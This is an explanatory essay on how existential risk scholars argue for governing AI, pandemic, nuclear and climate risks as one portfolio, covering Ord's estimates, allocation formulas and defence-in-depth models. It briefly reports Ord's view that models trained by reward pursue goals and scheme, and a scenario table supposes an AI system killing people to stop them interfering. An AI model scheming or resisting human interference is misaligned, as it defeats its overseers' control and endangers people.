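# How existential risk scholars argue for governing catastrophic risks as one portfolio

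## What it means to treat catastrophic risks as one portfolio

Existential risk studies is a small academic field that studies events that could wipe out humanity or kill a large part of it. These usually include advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change, along with natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Governments mostly handle these dangers separately. Diplomats negotiate over warheads, health ministries plan for pandemics, and climate policy has its own treaties. Several scholars in the field think this division is a mistake. They want someone to assess all the efforts against these risks as one portfolio and judge it by how much it lowers total risk, meaning the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens in a given period.

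The claim that catastrophic risks should be governed as one portfolio combines three proposals, and a reader can accept one without the others. Funders and governments could set priorities across the risks, moving money and staff to wherever more effort would lower total risk most. They could use the same measures and institutions for several risks, such as food reserves that would help after either a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption. Researchers could study the risks together in one field.

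None of the three requires a single regulator for everything. An office that compares nuclear war with pandemics does not need the power to inspect missile silos or license laboratories, and specialist agencies could keep those jobs. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, their introduction to a 2018 special issue of *Futures*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for "governance at multiple levels and on multiple timescales", which differs from governance by one central authority.

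### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Humanity could lose that potential even if people survive, for example through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide dictatorship that never ends.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, including disasters from which recovery is possible. The amount of harm required is set by convention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković brought the term into use with their edited book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and deliberately left the definition vague. They counted a disaster with 10 million deaths but not one with 10,000, and saw no need to draw a line in between. Other writers often set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, which today means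 more than 800 million people, about eighty times the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković considered sufficient.

Whether the influenza pandemic of 1918 counts as a global catastrophe depends on the definition. It killed tens of millions of people, and Bostrom and Cirkovic count it as one. On most estimates, though, it killed well under the 10% of people then alive that the stricter definition requires. It was not an existential catastrophe under either definition, because societies recovered and within a decade the world had more people than before.

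Both thresholds have drawbacks. A threshold of 10 million deaths includes ordinary illness. Bostrom and Cirkovic put deaths from cardiovascular disease at about 18 million a year and concede that one could call it an ongoing global catastrophe. If the threshold is 10% of humanity, recorded history offers only a handful of candidates, including the Black Death, so there is very little data to estimate from.

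Bostrom and Cirkovic sort risks by scope (from one person up to all future generations) and by intensity (from imperceptible through endurable to terminal). Global catastrophic risks are at the severe end of both scales, and existential risks are the worst subset of them. The practical difference is that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, so any defence has to come beforehand. How much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe with survivors depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not exist yet, which Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge is controversial. People who disagree about that weight could want different portfolios even if they agree on every probability.

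### Three institutes

Much of the argument for a portfolio comes from three small research groups.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 with Bostrom as its director. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough describes its mission as the study of humanity's big-picture questions, including the gravest dangers, and credits it with bringing the concept of existential risk to the world. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving member, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and called it an epitaph. Toby Ord worked at FHI when he published *The Precipice* (2020), in which he put a probability on each of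 the main existential risks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Dr Toby Ord* now lists him as a senior researcher there.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was founded in 2012 and is now one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. In a report on its work from around 2020, CSER named four research areas: biological risks, the global environment, AI, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate and AI, became director in March 2025, according to the institute's profile *Sonja Amadae*, and its 2026 staff page still lists Amadae as director.

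The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is an American think tank and, of the three groups, has pushed hardest for studying the risks as a connected system. By GCRI's account, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. According to GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), the core team peaked at five people in 2021–2022, and only Baum remained after Barrett left for a government job in late 2024. They considered disbanding, but GCRI has carried on. Baum's personal site (2026) lists a steady run of work this year, including a report with four co-authors on how militaries affect global catastrophic risk and a series on democracy.

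### The case for one field

Bostrom and Cirkovic begin their introduction by asking whether catastrophic risks make sense as a single subject, or whether their book is like a volume on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". The worry is fair, since an asteroid impact and a tyranny have little in common.

Existential risk scholars group these hazards together partly because they share causes and pathways. They trace the most likely global catastrophes to human activity, especially industry and advanced technology. A large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all disturb the climate by throwing soot and aerosols into the atmosphere. Many kinds of disaster would also do much of their damage indirectly, by breaking down social order, so the risks of nuclear terrorism and pandemics are tied to the general risk of societal collapse.

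Existential risk scholars also point to shared problems of method. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from craters and sky surveys, but nobody has a rigorous way to put a probability on a serious biological attack in the next decade, or on most of the largest risks. Researchers who studied only what they could measure well would therefore ignore much of what matters most. Observation selection effects also recur across risks. People can only look back on a history that their ancestors survived, so a record free of extinctions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argue that unprecedented events leave little data and few chances to learn. They want the field to borrow methods from elsewhere, such as horizon scanning, a structured search for emerging threats.

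Risks also have to be compared with one another, Bostrom and Cirkovic write, because attention is scarce and mitigation costs money. People who consider risks one at a time may fixate on one or two fashionable dangers and neglect others that are worse or easier to reduce. They may also adopt a precaution that lowers one risk but raises another they hadn't considered.

These arguments support different kinds of integration. Common methods justify shared textbooks and workshops, but not joint governance. Cancer researchers and crop scientists use the same statistics, and nobody proposes governing their fields together. Shared pathways justify joint models for the hazards that share them. A model of how to grow food under a dark sky can cover both nuclear war and supervolcanoes, but it may not need to include a hostile AI system. Only the need to compare risks applies to every risk on the list.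 It is also the most demanding argument, because it requires comparable estimates from very different specialists.

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing ten years after the book, add what seems to be the better argument for joint research.

 

[Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read "Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing ten years after the book, add a stronger argument for joint research."]

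Most early work dealt with "knock out" events, such as an asteroid strike or a runaway superintelligence. Several contributors to a special issue thought this focus too narrow, because a civilisation could also fail slowly, through stresses that feed on each other. Studies of past mass extinctions suggest a similar pattern, in which living communities lost resilience before an impact or eruption finished them off. Interactions between such stresses fall outside any single discipline, so specialists working alone will tend to miss them.

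The drawback of treating these risks together is that the field has no clear boundaries. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh admit that strict bounds may be hard to set, and they suggest that existential risk could also serve as a perspective for judging new technologies and institutions. They also say that attention to different types of risk need not be zero-sum. This is in tension with Bostrom and Cirkovic, whose argument for comparing risks starts from the premise that attention is scarce.

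### Does the field study the risks together?

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) offer the best evidence so far in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and got 3,437 results. They then measured how far the documents' reference lists overlapped. A shared reference counted for less the more documents in the set cited it. If fifty documents cited a book, for example, it added a fiftieth of a point to the similarity between any two of them. Software grouped the documents into clusters, and the researchers read titles and abstracts to remove irrelevant documents, such as papers on the "existential risk" an illness poses to a patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

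The literature has grown from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for about 60% of it, and about three quarters of authors are men. Many of the most prolific authors work or have worked at FHI, CSER, GCRI or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group that studies food supply after catastrophes. Critics inside the field, including Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, have complained that it is too narrow.

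Four of the ten clusters each cover one hazard or technology: AI, climate change, pandemics, and emerging biotechnology. Five span multiple hazards, at least by title: foundations, governance, risk management, reasoning about risk, and global resilience and food security. The last is transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. Several early researchers had ties to it.

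The literature looks less integrated once one reads what the clusters contain. The most common theme in the governance cluster is solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and only a few of its articles discuss the global governance of catastrophic risk as a whole. The cluster's share of the literature has also been falling. About a quarter of each year's publications are on AI. Nuclear war has no cluster, although Jehn and colleagues cite a count of United Nations documents in which it made up 69% of mentions of existential hazards.

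All ten clusters share some references, though sometimes very few. The largest overlaps are between the foundations cluster and the clusters on climate change and AI, but Jehn and colleagues suspect that many papers cite the founding texts mainly for a definition. Citing Bostrom for the meaning of "existential" does not show that a paper studies two risks together.

The food cluster is the clearest exception. Researchers in it start from what a catastrophe would do to harvests and ask which foods people could still produce if a volcano or a nuclear war blocked the sun. CSER takes a similar approach when it classifies catastrophes by the critical systems they would damage.

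This method can make papers look connected because they share references, even when their authors have done no joint analysis. Because it searches for only two phrases, it also misses relevant work that doesn't use them, including most research on nuclear winter and much technical AI safety research, which circulates on web forums. The missing nuclear cluster therefore shows that nuclear scholars and existential risk scholars rarely draw on each other's work, not that nuclear war goes unstudied.

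Newer work varies in how far it treats risks together. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) covers five risks in one volume, with specialists writing on their own subjects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* examines interactions more closely, but each pairing centres on how AI changes biological, cyber, nuclear or military dangers.

I think the field shares a vocabulary and a few founding texts, but it is still only a minority of scholars who study the risks jointly.

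GCRI blames part of its decline on a "siloed environment more interested in targeted work on specific risks", though Baum adds that the institute could have done a lot differently. The review partly supports this complaint. A small group of authors wrote most of the work in the foundations and food clusters, where much of the cross-risk thinking happens, while the other clusters have a wider range of authors. Of the four institutes where many of those prolific authors worked, one has closed and another ended 2024 with a core staff of one.

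## Comparing the risks and dividing effort among them

Dividing money or staff across catastrophic risks requires some idea of how large each risk is. The best-known estimates are in Ord's *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He put the chance from all risks together at 1 in 6.

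### Where Ord's numbers come from

The numbers are Ord's personal judgement. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), he said that he quotes scientific figures where they exist, such as the chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth. He puts his own estimates in a single, separate table, and he doesn't think the evidence in the book compels a reader to accept them. He gave numbers because a "serious" risk could mean a chance of one in a million or far higher.

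Ord bases his estimate of natural risk on our species' survival for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 2 in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower than 1% per century. Human-made risks have no such record. For AI, Ord multiplied two guesses: a 50% chance that someone builds something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He rated the risk from engineered pandemics far above that from natural ones because natural selection favours pathogens that spread, while a weapons programme or a death cult could aim to kill everyone.

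Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 already assumes that people will come to take the dangers seriously. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure would be about 1 in 3 if people mostly kept ignoring them. A risk may therefore look small in his table partly because Ord expects people to work on it, which complicates using the table to divide effort.

Toby Ord warned that his estimates show only orders of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether even that is too confident for unprecedented events. It also points out that "unaligned AI" is ambiguous, so Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for that risk may or may not include a dictator who seizes power with an obedient AI.

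In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reassessed the four main risks. He thought the climate risk had fallen because emissions were heading well below the worst standard scenario and the UN's climate panel had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which was now 2.5–4°C instead of 1.5–4.5°C. He thought the nuclear risk had risen, citing the war in Ukraine and the coming expiry of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia. On pandemics and AI, he saw large changes in both directions and no clear net effect. He gave no new estimates because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much.

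The AI part of that talk is the most dated, since it predates the advances of 2025 and 2026. In 2024, Ord took some comfort in language models not being inherently agents, and thought their abilities might level off near those of the people whose writing they learn from. According to the summary of a November 2025 podcast interview, *Toby Ord* (2025), he now describes models that pursue goals and even scheme as a result of reinforcement learning (training by reward). That undercuts his earlier reassurance about agency.

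### From probabilities to shares

To decide which risk should get the next dollar, Ord uses a test common among effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and time. The test multiplies three factors, so the largest risk does not always come first. Importance is the value of solving a problem, which for an existential risk is roughly its contribution to total risk. Tractability is how much the risk falls for a given percentage increase in effort. Neglectedness is how little effort the risk receives now.

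Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on a risk of 1 in 30, and that 1% more spending would cut the risk by a thousandth of its size. An extra $1 million then lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points. If the world already spent $1 billion a year, the same $1 million would raise spending by only 0.1% and reduce the risk by a tenth as much.

Ord first asks how the world should divide its effort if a planner could move all of it, which sets neglectedness aside. The answer is the ideal global portfolio. Each donor or government should then help bring the actual portfolio into line with the ideal, which makes neglectedness matter again. For example, the MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction before it withdrew. Its exit did not change the ideal share for nuclear war, but it widened the gap between that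 share and the actual one.

For Ord, the ideal portfolio also depends on how tractable each risk is. Under his Principle of Proportionality, effort should match each risk's share of total risk when the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more so. His probability estimates for the four main risks add up to about 13.5 percentage points, of which AI contributes 10. AI would therefore get about 74% of the effort, engineered pandemics 25%, and nuclear war and climate change 0.7% each.

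Actual spending is very different from this allocation. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that climate change receives over 10 times as much investment as engineered pandemics. On Ord's figures, pandemics should get about 33 times as much as climate change. Taken at face value, that is a mismatch of more than 300-fold, but the real mismatch is smaller because most climate spending has good reasons unrelated to extinction.

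The four-way split also leaves out much of Ord's list. He put the odds at 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopian regimes. Including these lowers AI's share of the budget to 53% and gives more than a quarter to dangers that are obscure or that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why effort should be proportional to risk

Critics of this part of the book complain that Ord states the principle without proof. In an endnote, he credits it to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers someone who knows the benefit of solving each problem but not its difficulty. He conjectures, also without proof, that the best approach is to work on all the problems at once, with resources proportional to the benefits.

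But the rule does follow if returns to effort are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of effort removes the same amount of a given risk. Let *p* be the size of a risk, *x* the effort spent on it and *k* its tractability. The reduction in risk is *kp* ln *x*, plus a constant, and one more unit of effort removes *kp*/*x*. In the best split, moving a unit of effort from one risk to another can't reduce the total risk, so *kp*/*x* must be the same for every risk. If *k* is also the same for every risk, *x* must be proportional to *p*.

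The case for logarithmic returns rests on not knowing how hard a problem is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an earlier post in the same series, models a research problem as one where effort achieves nothing until it reaches the threshold that solves the problem. If researchers don't know even the threshold's order of magnitude, going from $1 million to $2 million is about as likely to cross it as going from $100 million to $200 million. Cotton-Barratt finds a similar pattern in fields with many separate problems of widely varying difficulty, since people tend to solve the easy ones first. The logarithmic approximation can be inaccurate at the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety and the prevention of engineered pandemics may both be near the beginning.

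The more damaging complaint is that Ord says tractability matters but hardly tries to estimate it. His critics think the risks plainly differ in tractability. Biologists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas AI researchers disagree even about how a catastrophe would unfold. If doubling effort removes three times as large a fraction of the pandemic risk as of the AI risk, the ideal shares for AI and pandemics become equal, at just under 50% each.

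In an endnote, Ord offers a partial defence of treating the risks as equally tractable. His rule of thumb is that changing the odds of any event by a given factor should take about the same resources. Halving the odds of an AI catastrophe would lower its probability from 10% to 5.3%, and halving the odds of a nuclear one would lower it from 0.1% to 0.05%. Both probabilities fall by about half, so for risks this small the rule implies roughly equal tractability. This is a reasonable starting point for someone with no other information, but people who work on pandemics or AI have more information.

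### How risks combine

Humanity has to survive every risk, so if the four main risks are independent, the chance of surviving them all is 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.999 × 0.999, or 86.8%. Total risk is therefore 13.2%, slightly less than the 13.5% sum of the separate risks. Eliminating the pandemic risk would lower total risk by 3.0 percentage points if the AI risk remains, but by 3.3 points if the AI risk has already been eliminated, because an AI catastrophe could no longer cancel the benefit.

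These effects are small at Ord's probabilities but grow when the risks are large. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) give an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) instead of 3.2% (4% × 80%).

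They also tested whether people see this. In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks, knowing how likely each disaster was and how much spending would reduce that likelihood. The participants spread the money too evenly. They correctly gave more to risks that spending would reduce more, but put too little weight on which disasters humanity was least likely to survive.

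The experiment assumed constant returns, so the last million dollars spent on a risk did as much as the first. Under that assumption, if a dollar removed the same fraction of any risk, Ord's figures would imply spending the entire budget on AI. His ideal portfolio is therefore spread across risks because returns diminish. The participants were wrong to split the money evenly in the experiment, but doing so might be a sensible habit outside it.

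Independence is also a strong assumption. If engineered pandemics only ever struck in futures where AI also caused a catastrophe, eliminating them would not lower total risk while the AI risk remained. No one thinks the risks are linked that closely, but they do overlap. Ord himself worries that language models will help terrorists make pathogens, and it is unclear whether the AI budget or the pandemic budget should pay for preventing that.

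### Choosing actions within a budget

GCRI's founders start from the possible actions rather than the risks. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, measure the cost-effectiveness of an action as

(*P*₀ − *P*ₐ) × *X* / *C*

where *P*₀ is the probability of global catastrophe without the action, *P*ₐ the probability with it, *C* its cost and *X* the severity of the catastrophe. If *X* is the same for every catastrophe, it cancels out when one compares actions, which is convenient because nobody knows how to put a number on it.

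A funder with a fixed budget then has to find the set of actions that lowers the probability most. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after the traveller who must choose which items to pack in a limited space. Take a budget of $100 million and three invented actions:

| Action | Cost | Fall in probability of catastrophe | Fall per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety programme | $70 million | 1.4 points | 0.20 points |
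| Disease monitoring | $50 million | 0.9 points | 0.18 points |
| Nuclear crisis hotlines | $50 million | 0.8 points | 0.16 points |

A funder who started with the AI programme because it has the best return per dollar would lower the probability by 1.4 points and have $30 million left, which is too little to pay for either of the others. Funding disease monitoring and the hotlines instead would use the whole budget and lower the probability by 1.7 points (ignoring the small correction for combined risks).

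Baum and Barrett's general lesson is that a large risk may not offer the best opportunities for reducing risk, because the available actions may barely affect it or may cost too much. Unlike a list of shares, their method can also handle actions that lower several risks, or that lower one risk and raise another.

The formula is hard to use because a funder must estimate how far each action would change the probability of an event that has never happened, which is harder than estimating the probability itself. Ord's rule is best seen as a fallback for when those estimates are missing. The two methods don't conflict in principle, since the budget problem also gives proportional shares when returns are logarithmic, the risks are equally tractable and funders can divide money finely.

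### How far the shares move

Ord's own margin of error is wide enough for AI and pandemics to swap places at the top of his ranking. If the AI risk is three times lower than he thinks and the pandemic risk three times higher, the pandemic share is 74%. The share for nuclear war stays small, reaching only about 6% even if its risk is three times higher than he thinks and the AI and pandemic risks are each three times lower.

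Some critics disagree with Ord by far more than a factor of three. One of them, writing soon after the book came out, broke the pandemic risk into five steps and gave each a probability. An extinction-level pathogen must be possible (1%), someone must become able to make it within a century (10%), someone must produce and release it (20%), and then both public policy (10%) and medicine (10%) must fail. The product is 1 in 500,000, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. A similar four-step calculation gave an AI risk of 1 in 2,000. With these two figures and Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change, AI would get 20% of the effort and pandemics almost nothing.

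The critic is right that readers can inspect these steps, which they can't do with Ord's single numbers. But the method has its own bias toward low estimates, since anyone who splits an event into enough steps and calls each one unlikely will get a tiny number. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because a group skilled enough to build such a pathogen might also design it to defeat medicines. The critic concedes that nobody should take the figures very seriously. Part of the AI argument also relied on the limits of deep learning at the time, and much of that is out of date.

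A larger set of estimates comes from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters' median estimates of the chance that a catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 4% for nuclear war, 2.13% for AI and 0.8% for engineered pathogens. The set has no matching figure for climate change.

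| Risk | Ord | Critic's AI and pandemic figures, Ord's for the rest | Superforecasters (10% of humanity killed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 74% | 20% | 31% |
| Engineered pandemics | 25% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear war | 0.7% | 40% | 58% |
| Climate change | 0.7% | 40% | no figure |

Nuclear war rises from under 1% of the portfolio to more than half. AI's share also depends on the choice of forecasters. It rises from 31% to 71% if the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe is replaced with 12%, the median given by the AI experts in the tournament.

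Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The results therefore do not yet show which group's forecasts to believe. Even if one group had done better, accuracy over three years would be weak evidence of accuracy over eighty.

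Ord's defenders can fairly reply that every budget implies some weighting of the risks, and that critics can at least correct a published number. His figures strongly support spending more on engineered pandemics, which would deserve more funding than they get even if his estimate were several times too high, but they cannot justify a precise split between pandemics and AI.

### What counts as a catastrophe

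The superforecasters' column differs from Ord's partly because they had different views about the world, and partly because they were predicting disasters that kill 10% of humanity, most of which would leave survivors who could rebuild. We cannot fully separate these effects using the tournament's results. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the main round omitted questions about extinction from pathogens because its funders worried about spreading hazardous information.

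How much the choice of event should matter depends on what happens after a disaster. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between the 99% disaster and none at all. Baum and Barrett reply that this assumes the survivors would recover quickly. They might never recover, and the loss could then be comparable to extinction. Even a civilisation that recovered might reach its greatest achievements later, or fall permanently short of what it would otherwise have been.

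Ord already counts an unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe, so the dispute is largely about how likely recovery is. In 2024 Ord said there was no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to extinction, and no solid story of how such a war would permanently end civilisation. Together, his estimate of 1 in 1,000 and the superforecasters' 4% imply that about 1 in 40 nuclear wars of that size would destroy humanity's potential. If such a war were on average half as bad as extinction, nuclear war would count for 2 percentage points instead of 0.1, and its share of the four-risk portfolio would rise from 0.7% to about 13%. Under the same weighting, climate change would also count for more if it is much more likely to cause a recoverable disaster than a permanent one.

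Baum and Barrett call the aftermath of global catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the field, and few people have studied it. They also allow that even a few deaths might have permanent effects, so saving one life for certain could be worth more than a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. If so, almost any policy could compete for the same funding. They leave this comparison open and avoid it in their own formula by treating all global catastrophes as equally severe.

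A more recent objection is that even people who care mainly about the far future should not aim to minimise total risk. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue against Nick Bostrom's principle that one should simply maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They imagine governments deciding whether to form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make the future permanently 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. Forming it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what it could be, but Bostrom's principle still recommends it.

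The principle would be safe to follow if nearly all futures were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, because the chance of getting a near-best future would then be almost all that mattered. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation would eventually approach the best one. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, partly because groups with different values might divide up the future's resources, and some would use them far better than others. They would therefore also put effort into influencing which values and institutions become permanent this century, for instance by delaying irreversible decisions or preventing any one country or company from controlling advanced AI.

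The 5% in MacAskill and Assadi's example is hypothetical, and estimates of how present choices affect the value of the distant future would be even less certain than Ord's. Total risk also already includes the worst case, a permanent global tyranny. MacAskill and Assadi still think reducing existential risk is important. But their example shows that a funder can't approve a measure based only on its effect on total risk. If the measure would be hard to undo, the funder would also need to check for lasting harms that fall short of catastrophe.

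## Finding measures that reduce several risks at once

Agencies that each handle one catastrophic risk will undervalue measures that reduce several. Suppose a food reserve costs $60 million and is worth $40 million to an office for nuclear war and $30 million to an office for volcanic eruptions. Neither office would buy it alone, although it is worth $70 million to the two together. Joint work is worthwhile only if such measures exist. If the risks had only their size in common, governments could rank them once and give each specialist agency its share of the money.

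### Sorting catastrophes by what they damage

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, break a global catastrophe into three parts. A threat has to push a critical system, such as the human body or the food supply, past the point where it works. The damage has to spread worldwide through air and water, through human networks such as air travel, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. And people have to fail to prevent or contain it. A failed harvest in one region is a disaster but not a global catastrophe, because the failure doesn't spread to the rest of the world.

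A CSER team applied this scheme to two risks in a submission to the UK Parliament, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues' *Written evidence (RSK0063)*:

| | Pandemic | Climate-driven food crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | The human body | Agriculture |
| Worldwide spread | Transport and human contact | The global weather system |
| Failure to prevent or contain | People identify and contain the disease too slowly | Conflicting interests let the damage persist |

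Both crises would threaten the food supply. A severe pandemic would keep farm workers and dockers at home, so food could run short even after a good harvest. Both would also require governments to agree on a response while under strain, and CSER's researchers think political polarisation is making that harder for democracies. The response to Covid-19 gives some support to this view. Ord noted in 2024 that countries and parties united against the virus at first but split along the usual lines within months.

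The overlap is clearer for disasters that could darken the sky. Foods that people can produce without sunlight would help after an asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war, whereas deflecting asteroids does nothing about volcanoes or nuclear weapons. Avin and colleagues conclude that such foods may deserve more attention than someone studying one hazard at a time would give them. They add that a measure doesn't deserve priority just because it addresses several risks, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probabilities of the disasters also matter.

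Their scheme is better at finding shared damage than shared causes. They mapped eight scenarios by critical system and type of spread, but left out failures of prevention because these would split each scenario into many. A pandemic that starts because a government neglected veterinary surveillance therefore appears on the map as the same event as one that starts with a laboratory leak, although the two need different remedies.

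### Three chances to stop an extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), study a narrower problem: how a harmful process could go on to kill everyone. It would have to get past three defence layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. They work through five scenarios:

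| Scenario | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it ends humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | Infection spreads step by step | People carry the virus everywhere |
| Asteroid strike | Nature | The effects are global at once | Crops fail for years |
| False alarm sets off a nuclear war | Accident | A few people can launch many weapons | Crops fail in a nuclear winter |
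| Proxy war turns nuclear | Conflict | A few people can launch many weapons | Civilisation collapses for good, and a later disaster kills the survivors |
| AI system improves unexpectedly fast | Nobody foresees the harm | One technical advance brings great power | The system kills people to stop them interfering |

The two nuclear wars begin and end differently. Better warning systems would help prevent the war that starts with a false alarm, and diplomacy would help prevent the other. The false-alarm war ends the same way as the asteroid strike, so the same food plans would work for both.

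The probability *p* that a risk causes extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that it then leads to extinction. If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of them gives 0.05%.

Cutting different factors by the same number of percentage points lowers the chance of extinction by different amounts. Taking two points off *c* lowers it to 0.08%, while taking two points off *e* lowers it to 0.06%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with the same money. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and hard to reduce, so the money should go to deflection and food security.

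When every layer has a decent chance of stopping a risk, they recommend spending on all three, because the cheapest improvements in any layer run out. Suppose the first halving of *c* costs $10 million and each further one costs twice as much as the last, while the first halving of *g* or *e* costs $50 million. A planner with $30 million should spend it all on prevention, halving *c* twice. A planner with $170 million should halve *c* three times and *g* and *e* once each, which cuts the risk to 1/32 of its original size, compared with 1/16 from spending on prevention alone.

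The case for splitting the budget therefore depends on the budget being large and on each layer becoming more expensive to improve as it gets better. It fails for projects that are useless until complete, such as a shelter that cannot yet feed its occupants, because dividing the money could leave every project unfinished. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also ignore interactions between the layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic are a response measure, but they might delay research on a treatment that would make the disease survivable.

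They wrote the formula for a single risk and left the split between risks to later work, but the formula extends easily to several risks. If three separate risks each have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, a measure that halves *e* for all of them lowers total risk by about 0.15 percentage points, three times as much as halving it for one. Such measures should be easier to find in the later layers, because risks with very different origins can all lead to famine. Prevention usually has to deal with the source of each risk, though restricting access to dangerous information, for example, could stop many kinds of malicious attack.

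### Risk factors and great-power war

Some conditions weaken the defences against many risks without threatening extinction themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of regional wars, which can make countries less willing to cooperate on anything else. They also describe a small-scale precedent in the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the airport was too crowded to keep taxiing planes off the take-off route, as it usually would.

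Ord calls such conditions risk factors, and conditions that lower existential risk, such as better education, security factors. He told Wiblin and colleagues that one can measure a risk factor by imagining the coming century without it, with everything else unchanged, and estimating how far total risk would fall. He guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of that risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his 1 in 6 estimate is about 1.7 percentage points.

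That is about 17 times the 0.1 points Ord gives nuclear war as a direct risk, and far more than he gives asteroids. Great-power war must therefore add to total risk mostly by increasing other dangers, such as weapons not yet invented or a rushed race to build AI. If diplomats could reduce the danger of great-power war by even 1%, total risk would fall by about as much as if they had removed a sixth of Ord's direct nuclear risk. He complained that effective altruists tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who tries to ease tension between the United States and China.

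The contributions of different factors don't have to add up to the total risk. If a catastrophe requires both a war and a weak international response, removing either one prevents it, so each factor's contribution is the whole risk of that catastrophe. A planner who added the contributions together would count the same catastrophe twice.

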